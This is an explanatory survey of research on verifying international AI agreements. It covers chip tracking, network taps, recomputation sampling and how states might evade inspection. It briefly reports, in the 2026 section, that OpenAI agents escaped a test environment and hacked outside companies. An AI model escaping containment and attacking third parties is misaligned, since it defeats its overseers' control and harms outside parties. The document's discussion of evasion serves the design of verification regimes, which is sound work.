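# Verifying International Agreements on AI: Research Agendas and Open Problems

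## What problem does verification of AI agreements set out to solve?

In arms control and AI governance, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. For AI, it would let one state establish, for example, that another has trained no model above an agreed size, or that it tested whether its models could help with biological weapons before releasing them. Such agreements are still proposals. Researchers are working on verification now because they expect states to refuse limits they cannot check, and because some of the equipment may take years to build. Three long works set out the research agenda: a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

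Verifying AI agreements is hard because the evidence is largely secret. It includes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model, which let anyone who copies them run it), the algorithms behind it and its users' data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a summary by the team behind the Oxford report, describes an ideal scheme as one that would show one actor that another follows the rules while protecting the most important secrets of both. The Oxford team points out that without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. Tools that showed everything would let the inspector's government steal the model.

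### A two-state example

Suppose states A and B both run large AI programs, and both think a race between them makes a shared disaster more likely. In scores invented for illustration, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. When neither can see what the other is doing, A does better by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, when both could have gotten 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the comparison to AI companies as well.

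Now suppose the two states sign an agreement with inspections. If A cheats, B notices with probability p early enough to restart its own program, and A gets 2. Otherwise A gets 4. Cheating gives A 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p on average, against 3 for complying, so A does better by complying when p is above one half. But if B notices only after A has built a lead worth 3.5 to A, A does better by cheating even when detection is certain. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore ask for warnings that are reliable and come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

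Inspections can also harm A by exposing its secrets. If this lowers A's payoff by c, the agreement is worth only 3 − c to A. When c is above 1, A would rather race. So a workable scheme needs a high p and a low c, and much of the technical work in this field is an attempt to get both.

The example assumes that each state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. A government that expects to win the race, or doubts the danger, would rank the outcomes differently, and no inspection regime would persuade it to sign. Baker and colleagues reply that views of the danger can change fast. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. Their suggestion that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect is reasonable but speculative.

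There is more direct evidence that distrust holds states back. When asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. They add that the lack of verification makes policy blunt. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to whole countries, even for harmless uses. If sellers could check how buyers use the chips, they could perhaps sell more of them at no greater risk.

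### Chips, workloads and evidence

Companies build and run advanced AI on AI chips, processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, and connect them with fast cables so that many chips can share one job, called a workload. During training, the chips adjust a model's weights over weeks or months until the model performs well. The finished model then produces outputs, such as answers to users' questions, in a process called inference. Computing power, or compute, is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

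The Prover, which may be a state or a company under its authority, has to show its compliance. The Verifier, which may be another state or an international body, checks it. Under a treaty between two AI powers, each would play both roles. The process starts with a declaration, in which the Prover confidentially reports what chips it owns and what it used them for. The Verifier then needs evidence that the Prover could not have made up afterwards.

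One source of such evidence is the hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. Suppose a Prover gives the Verifier a hash of its training code in March, and in June the Verifier asks to have the code examined inside a secured facility. The Prover has to produce the original code, because an altered version would not match the hash. Until then, the Verifier learns nothing about the code, because in practice nobody can work back from a hash to an unknown file.

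Other evidence comes from devices in the data center. A network tap sits on a cable and copies or hashes the data that pass through it. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the cables between a data center and the outside world. In their design, the Verifier gets only hashes, and the Prover watches the same outgoing signal through an optical splitter to check that nothing else leaks out. An analog sensor measures a physical trace of computing, such as power draw. A power meter helps to estimate how much work the chips do, though it cannot show what they are working on. If the declared workloads account for only 60 percent of the estimated work, the Prover would need to explain the rest.

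### Why the agendas track compute, and only at large scale

Compute is easier to track than the other inputs to AI development, which include data, algorithms, electricity and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and carry it across a border. AI chips are specialized products that inspectors can count. They come from a small number of manufacturers, and a frontier project needs thousands of them, along with buildings to house and cool them. A chip-hour used for one workload is also unavailable for another, so a Verifier can add up the declared uses and compare the total with what the chips could have done. This method doesn't work for data, because a developer can use the same data any number of times.

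Electricity use is a closer alternative to compute as a quantity to monitor. Wasil and colleagues think that a good measurement of the energy reaching a data center would give a fair approximation of the FLOP performed there. But they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could hide a data center's consumption by placing the data center inside a power plant. Power readings therefore work better as a check on compute measurements than as a replacement for them.

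Compute has a serious drawback because it is far more dual-use than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track, as Cankaya and colleagues observe. The same chips can run a chatbot, a drug-discovery program or a forbidden training run. The Verifier can establish little by counting chips unless it also learns something about what they computed, which again raises the problem of secrecy.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. As a rough example, Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the largest training runs of 2024. The limit spares universities and small firms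 from inspection, which matters because verification can also do harm. Baker and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information, slower innovation and the concentration of power among the dangers. However, the limit also excludes anything a small group of chips can do, which will include more as algorithms improve.

### Where verification stops

A Verifier might prove that a training run used fewer than X operations, or that a model scored below Y on a test of dangerous skills, but that wouldn't show that these limits make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of limits to other work. They can do so because most of the technical problem is the same whatever the rule. The Verifier has to identify which models, data and code the Prover used, then run the agreed tests on them. Separating verification from the choice of rules also lets engineers start before diplomats have settled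 on a text. The paper breaks the technical problem into four subgoals, which cover declared and undeclared computing.

Enforcement, meaning what happens after a violation is discovered, is also separate from verification, and Wasil and colleagues list it as a subject for future research. The two overlap in places. If a Prover refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Some verification mechanisms could also be used for enforcement, such as a chip that its overseers can switch off, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

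### History of the field

Early work focused more on companies than on states. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors, examined how AI developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders can check. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* addressed large training runs. It proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training, and that Provers keep records that inspectors could later use to confirm how those weights were produced.

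Wasil and colleagues followed in 2024 with a survey of ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their location. They called it an initial step and based it on the literature on AI and on arms control, and on informal interviews with experts in technical AI governance. For each method that a state can use without another state's consent, they also described ways to evade it, such as building data centers underground to hide them from satellites.

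The three agendas are more ambitious. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harack and colleagues examined how verification might work in five families of possible agreements. In their summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they describe themselves as cautious optimists. They think agreements that resemble older ones are about as verifiable as those were, but that it may take a few years of intense effort before anyone can check the content of highly sensitive computations. They address companies, nonprofits and individuals as well as states.

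Baker and colleagues wrote for policy professionals and technical researchers. Three of the five authors work at RAND, an American policy research organization, and a fourth is Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 paper. They combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches, though many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested. Interviews and reading are a good way to collect ideas and objections, but they cannot show that a device would survive an attack by a determined state, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and adversarial testing.

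### The demand in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reported. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing or redirecting development so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

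Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter was published. By early August, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The letter describes the same problem as the two-state example, with each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not use the word "verification", but some signatories made the connection themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

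In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the OpenAI incident showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei calls this the key step for making commitments verifiable, and Anthropic adopted it at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (McKay, 2026) summarizes the possible agreements at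 that level, which range from a ban on plainly malicious uses, through testing before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to full pacing or even a pause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised evaluators the same access in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Critics doubted the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. McKay called talk of AI doom a marketing device. Verification is meant to make trust in anyone's motives unnecessary, so it partly answers these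 suspicions, but only if companies do not pick their own inspectors.

The steps that followed were mostly voluntary and American. At the end of September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to confirm that it keeps both commitments, but the Chinese government would have to trust what those evaluators report.

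In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He urges the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He also welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though each government would decide what to report.

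## Into what goals and subgoals do the agendas divide the problem?

Baker and colleagues begin with the broad claim that everything a Prover did with large amounts of AI compute complied with the rules. No single test could confirm that, so they divide it into smaller claims that separate tests could address. They start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. For example, every entry in a list of AI chips could be correct even if the list omitted a whole data center.

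### From one goal to four subgoals

The framework has two goals. Goal 1 is to verify that the Prover's declared uses of compute comply with the rules. Goal 2 is to verify that the Prover has no large undeclared uses.

A Prover could break the rules in a declared use by lying about it, for example by declaring that a training run produced a small medical model when it produced a large general one. It could also tell the truth about something forbidden and hope that nobody notices. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a declared dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences and an openly declared deployment that lacks a required approval. Goal 1 therefore needs one check on accuracy and another on content. Goal 2 also divides in two, because an undeclared workload could run on chips the Verifier knows about or on chips it has never heard of. This gives four subgoals, each of which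 is a claim to verify:

- 1.A: The Prover used its compute in the ways it declared.
- 1.B: The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- 2.A: The Prover made no large undeclared use of the clusters it declared.
- 2.B: The Prover has no large undeclared clusters that it could use for violations.

Subgoal 1.A has three cases. For training, the Verifier checks whether the declared code and data produced the declared weights. For inference, it checks whether the declared model produced the declared outputs. The third case is non-AI computing, which matters because a Prover could label a forbidden training run a weather simulation. Subgoal 2.B covers hidden clusters inside known data centers, for instance in a concealed room, and standalone clusters elsewhere. Chips scattered over many sites count as one cluster if a single organization controls them.

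The four claims together imply compliance because they cover every large use of compute by the Prover. If the Prover declared the use, the declaration is accurate (1.A) and the work it describes is allowed (1.B). An undeclared large use would have to run either on a declared cluster, which 2.A rules out, or on an undeclared one, which 2.B rules out.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If a Verifier is 95 percent sure of each claim, and its errors are independent, it is only about 81 percent sure of all four (0.95⁴). To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, it would need to be about 97 percent sure of each claim.

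Baker and colleagues separate 2.A from 2.B, which spares them from assessing every pairing of a method for known clusters with a method for hidden ones. With five methods for each, they have ten methods to study instead of 25 combinations. The division also separates secrets of different value. Declarations of use contain weights, data and code, which a rival could exploit directly, while declarations of ownership mostly concern where the chips are. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing locations when they told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

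### One rule, four checks

Suppose a treaty forbids deploying a frontier model widely until agreed tests show that its risks are manageable. A Prover declares that it trained a model, tested it in May and has offered it to users since June.

Under 1.A, the Verifier checks that the declared training produced this model and that the answers users have received since June came from it. Otherwise the Prover could test a weak model and serve a stronger one under the same name. Under 1.B, the Verifier runs the agreed tests, or confirms the results from May, and checks that approval came before deployment. Under 2.A, it looks for signs that the declared chips also served an untested model without the Prover declaring it. Under 2.B, it looks for a hidden data center serving such a model.

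Testing the Prover's public chatbot would miss deployments the public never sees, such as a disinformation campaign or a hacking operation. A dishonest Prover might also recognize the inspectors' questions and answer them with a safer model.

Even if all four claims hold, they cover only large-scale use, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without wide deployment. They think on-chip features and network taps might eventually cover small deployments too. The other approaches probably could not, since a small deployment needs few people and its power use could fall within a meter's margin of error.

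Some rules need fewer checks. To enforce a cap on how much compute a state owns, the Verifier needs only 2.B, because it doesn't matter how the state uses the chips. To confirm that a company runs the model its customers pay for, and not a cheaper one, the Verifier needs only 1.A. The deployment rule needs all four checks because it is a prohibition, which a Prover could break anywhere.

### Small violations that add up

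A Prover could also keep its violation of each subgoal below the threshold for "large-scale" but exceed the threshold in total. It might misdeclare part of a training run, do another part on declared chips during their idle hours, and do the rest in a small hidden data center.

Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this. If the agreement covers uses above some amount T, the checks under each of the two goals should look for anything above T/2, since two parts that are each smaller than T/2 cannot add up to T. For each subgoal, they would halve the threshold again, to T/4. In the previous section's example, 5,000 H100 chips running for 90 days performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. To rule out a violation of that size, the checks under each subgoal would have to catch 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1,250 chips running for the same period.

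The buffer makes the argument sound again, but it requires each check to detect a smaller number of chips. In a state with a million such chips, 1,250 chips are about 0.1 percent of the total, and a power measurement with an error of 1 percent would miss them. Baker and colleagues accept that a small fraction of all compute may disappear in the margin of error. They add that states might set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers already work near that scale. With a threshold of 400,000 chips, each check would need to find 100,000, or a tenth of the state's chips. That would be far easier, but the higher threshold would leave much more computing unchecked.

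### The weakest link

Suppose a scheme would detect a violation with probability 0.95 under subgoal 1.A, 0.9 under 1.B, 0.8 under 2.A and 0.3 under 2.B. The average is about 0.74, but the Prover chooses where to cheat, so a rational Prover would build a hidden data center (2.B) and face a 0.3 chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest subgoal.

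In the two-state example of the previous section, complying was the better choice only if the chance of timely detection was above one half. At 0.3, cheating brings 4 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4 on average, against 3 for complying, so the state cheats even though three of the four checks are excellent. Improving 2.B from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.8, so the state complies, while improving 1.A from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves it at 3.4.

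Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a simplification. The easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive. If a secret data center costs the cheat the equivalent of 0.5 points, the 3.4 falls to 2.9 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. Spreading a violation over several subgoals can lower or raise the risk of discovery. If the cheat splits the work into four parts, each with an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk is about 19 percent, compared with 30 percent for putting everything in the hidden data center. If each part carries a 10 percent risk, the total rises to about 34 percent, and the data center is the safer choice.

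The cheater also has to know which check is weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore see some value in keeping parts of a scheme secret, though a state is unlikely to trust equipment in its own data centers that it cannot examine. They suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and withholding others.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues define a verification mechanism as any method that helps with at least one subgoal. A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four subgoals, so a complete layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. They identify six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices, with network taps in one and analog sensors in the other. The remaining three depend mainly on people: whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

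| Layer | 1.A: accurate declarations | 1.B: required properties | 2.A: no undeclared use of known clusters | 2.B: no hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips certify their workloads | Chips run confidential tests | Certificates cover all the chips' work | Chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic matches declared work | Tests on separate, secured chips | No unexplained traffic | Tracking of chips from factory to disposal |
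| Analog sensors | Recomputation of samples | Tests on separate, secured chips | Power draw and similar readings match declared work | Locked servers that refuse forbidden work |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from researchers | Reports from researchers | Reports from researchers and cluster managers | Reports from builders and suppliers |
| Interviews | Questions to researchers | Questions to researchers | Questions to researchers and cluster managers | Questions to builders and suppliers |
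| Intelligence | Human, signals and cyber intelligence | Human, signals and cyber intelligence | Human, signals and cyber intelligence | Human, signals and cyber intelligence |

Each row of the table is a complete layer. Each column shows how many ways a Verifier would have to catch one kind of cheating, and the columns matter more for the weakest subgoal. If three independent methods each have a 0.3 chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. That would raise the chance of meeting the weak subgoal in the earlier example above one half, even if no single method improved.

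The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, but they are only "largely" so. The two device-based layers use the same method for 1.B, so a flaw in the secured test facility would weaken both. Their methods for 2.B are interchangeable. Chips that block forbidden work help only after someone has found the older chips that lack this feature. A small, loyal and closely watched team might defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews.

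But layers can also strengthen one another. To sabotage a security feature, a state might need specialists to find a flaw in the chip or technicians to tamper with it, and any of them could reveal the sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the layers that rely on people to both provide evidence and protect the technical layers. They list 15 further mechanisms, including satellite images and financial audits, only as supplements, because each is either too limited to complete a subgoal or clearly possible to evade.

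### Other ways to divide the problem

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organize their agenda around three things governments might want to do: locate AI chips, make sure that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirm that the results of model evaluations are authentic. They chose these goals to show the range of available methods and connect with earlier research, and do not present them as the best aims for a treaty. They think a better aim might be to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for all frontier development. A fourth part of their report covers methods that serve many aims, such as whistleblowing and AI systems that carry out inspections.

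Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from possible agreements. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, and agreements to transfer knowledge or chips if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but expect that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They give only a "maybe" to detecting AI emergencies in the same period, and expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

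Harack and colleagues see the central difficulty as showing that computations followed agreed rules without revealing the computations. They treat this as one problem, while Baker and colleagues divide it into 1.A, 1.B and 2.A. In the schemes Harack and colleagues describe, the Prover commits to its data and code with hashes, and the agreed tests later run in a neutral facility that both sides have inspected.

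Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem differently, by where the chips are. An agreement has to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules (which they call escape from the control regime), bring newly made chips under control, and find existing chips that their owners have hidden. They sorted the measures in eight proposals, including those of the three main agendas, into these categories and found that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape.

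| Source | Part of its division | Closest subgoals of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Locate AI chips | 2.B |
| Scher and Thiergart | Rule out a large training run on known chips | 1.A and 2.A, for one kind of rule |
| Scher and Thiergart | Authenticate evaluations | 1.B, with 1.A to establish which model it is |
| Harack and colleagues | Show that data center computations follow rules | 1.A, 1.B and 2.A |
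| Koopmanschap and Barten | Prevent escape from control | 1.A, 1.B and 2.A |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Prevent uncontrolled acquisition of new chips | 2.B, for new chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Detect hidden capacity | 2.B, for existing chips |

Other works sort methods instead of claims, so their categories resemble the layers more than the subgoals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, first considers how to turn governance aims into checkable claims. It then distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it calls complementary. Sorting by method helps governments decide what to fund or negotiate. It is less useful for finding gaps, because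 a state could adopt a method of every kind and still have no good way to find a hidden cluster.

Engineers who build the equipment tend to work on narrower claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, gives three examples: a set of chips performs only inference, the chips serve a particular model that passed certain tests, and a training run uses the agreed code and data. Each covers only part of the framework. Verifying all three for every chip in a building would not show what chips elsewhere are doing. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims they most need verified, because some tools can verify only one.

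### Disagreements of substance

The agendas agree on much, including the central role of chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because Scher and Brundage also co-wrote the Oxford report. The agendas differ on several points that would change what a state builds.

The agendas differ on how much a Verifier has to know about permitted work. For Scher and Thiergart, showing that most of the chips were doing something else is enough to rule out a large training run. They see promise in coarse evidence, such as limits on the data that can flow between small groups of chips, because the Prover would not have to reveal code. Baker and colleagues treat sorting workloads into training and inference as a supplement, because most rules concern what kind of model someone trained or deployed, which sorting cannot check. The boundary is also blurring as developers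 increasingly use inference to generate training data. A market for chips specialized in inference has grown since 2024, but MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report from their own institute, warns that a determined state might train models on them anyway. The coarse approach could be quicker and less intrusive for a simple cap on training, but it would not be enough for the deployment rule discussed above.

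Researchers also disagree about how much verification should rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues count them as full layers of verification but call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based methods too unreliable and too great a security risk to verify an agreement on their own, but value them as a parallel check that states could set up quickly. The more cautious view looks stronger in the long run, because as AI systems take over research and engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it. Over the next few years, however, states may have little else, because the technical layers still need substantial research.

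The agendas also disagree about scale. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed, and that treaties may have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centers too. Scher and Thiergart also worry about scattered training, so they prefer to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues include scattered chips in 2.B only when they add up to thousands.

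Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous systems come to need less compute, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips would remain workable, though at a higher cost, but searching for existing hidden chips would become intractable. On this account, 2.B is the weakest part of a scheme, and it gets weaker with time. Their conclusion depends on the generous assumption that a combination of inspectors, cameras and chip mechanisms would be sufficient inside known facilities, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Baker and colleagues agree that no scheme could block a given capability forever, and they see verification as a way to watch the frontier while societies prepare defenses.

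The agendas also differ on what counts as success. Baker and colleagues mostly ask how likely a scheme is to detect a violation. Scher and Thiergart want a scheme to make violations far harder to carry out, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times, a 90-day run would take about 25 years. By this standard, a scheme could succeed without detecting a violation if hiding it slowed the violator down enough.

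A threshold set in the thousands of chips would not cover the early stages of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But an agreement that restricted research itself would need different checks. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, and only five concern what declared chips are doing. Most of the others deal with people and organizations, such as resident auditors, reviews of research plans and searches under international warrants.

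## How can a Verifier confirm that declared computing was done as declared?

A Prover might declare that it used its chips throughout June to answer users' questions with a certain model, or throughout the spring to train that model on a certain dataset. Subgoal 1.A is to confirm such statements. Most proposals rely on recomputation, which means rerunning a declared workload, or a sample of it, to see whether the results match. The Verifier needs to repeat only a tiny part of the work, as long as the Prover committed to all its records beforehand and could not predict which ones the Verifier would choose.

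Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties a declaration should have. It is faithful if running the declared workload produces the claimed results, and unique if nobody could in practice have written it without running that workload. A rerun tests only faithfulness. Uniqueness needs further checks because a Prover may be able to construct records that match a rerun even though its chips did something else. This risk is greatest in training.

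### From declaration to disclosure

The most detailed account of the procedure is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper that MIRI released in June. The design exists only on paper, and Cankaya asks specialists to find the mistakes in it. It is meant to identify every run of a model, because coarse totals, such as the FLOP used in training, reveal little about what a model is used for.

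Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data center. Network taps hash all traffic in and out of the servers, without marking where one request ends and the next begins. As in the earlier tap design, the Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover checks them against its own copy of the traffic. The Prover then stores the traffic, or what is needed to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest recording which hashes belong to which job. It may give the Verifier a coarse version that, for example, labels one range of hashes as a chatbot answer and the next as a file download. The Prover keeps the full manifest, which can include the text and a compressed sample of the model's internal values.

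Weeks later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a closed facility in the Prover's data center. The Prover must supply the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries, and the details needed for a rerun, such as the software version. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each have a small cluster there that they trust, and all three clusters receive the same inputs. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the request, runs the declared model on it and compares the result with the declared one. The clusters then test whether the work was allowed, which is part of subgoal 1.B.

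A state may not trust any chip that is fast enough to run a large model. Cankaya would therefore pair an untrusted fast chip with a small, simple device that the state trusts. The simple device sends the inputs to the chip, withholds the output that the Prover claimed, and compares the chip's output with the claimed one. Because a sabotaged chip doesn't have the claimed output to copy, it has to do the calculation.

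Results leave the facility only if the clusters agree. If a sample passes, the Verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about, and if it fails, the hashes of the suspicious data. A Prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails outright. A rerun with a different result calls for an investigation, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Even withholding results can leak information, because the Verifier's machine could cause a disagreement on purpose to signal one bit of secret data. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance how many such disagreements they will tolerate.

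The Prover has to keep a great deal of data, including users' prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model on the same data. Privacy is the bigger difficulty, since some AI companies let customers opt out of all data retention. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after perhaps a few days, or letting large customers keep their own. Cankaya prefers to keep them longer, so that inspectors can re-examine old samples with better software and a cheater has to evade tools that do not exist yet. Both aims are reasonable, and a treaty would have to set a retention period that balances them.

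### How many samples are enough?

If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k independent random challenges all miss the false ones is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a Prover misreports 0.1 percent of its records and a Verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance that they all miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the Verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching the Prover.

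The formula does not include the total number of records, so a Verifier needs 3,200 challenges whether the Prover has a million records or a trillion. The fraction of records it must check therefore falls as data centers grow. The table, from Cankaya's system overview, shows how detection improves with the number of samples. The last column gives the largest share of false records that could still be present, at 95 percent confidence, when every sample passes.

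| Samples checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Share that a clean result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

Sampling can find violations that a power meter would miss. In the previous section's example, a forbidden job occupied 1,250 of a state's million chips, well within a meter's 1 percent error. If the Prover had declared that job as something else, and every record stood for the same amount of computing, p would be 0.125 percent and 3,200 challenges would have about a 98 percent chance of finding it. The challenges cannot find a job that the Prover never declared and that left no trace in the hashed traffic.

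The formula assumes that a rerun always detects a false record. If it does so only half the time, the 96 percent in the first example falls to about 80 percent. A small share of requests can also be a large number of them. In Cankaya's reference case, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 percent of those is 17 million.

False alarms limit sampling too. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed to match, an audit of 3,200 samples would have a 27 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A cheat who was caught could then blame a malfunction, and Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if that excuse is plausible. Genuine hardware errors are much rarer. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation, and a second rerun would expose most of those. Ordinary rounding causes mismatches much more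 often.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A large model performs billions of these additions for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the chip splits them into groups that it adds in parallel.

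The grouping depends partly on the chip, because each generation has its own way of adding products together, fixed in hardware. It also depends on software libraries, which choose how to divide larger sums. That choice can change with an update or with the batch, the set of requests that a chip processes together, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet hours. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

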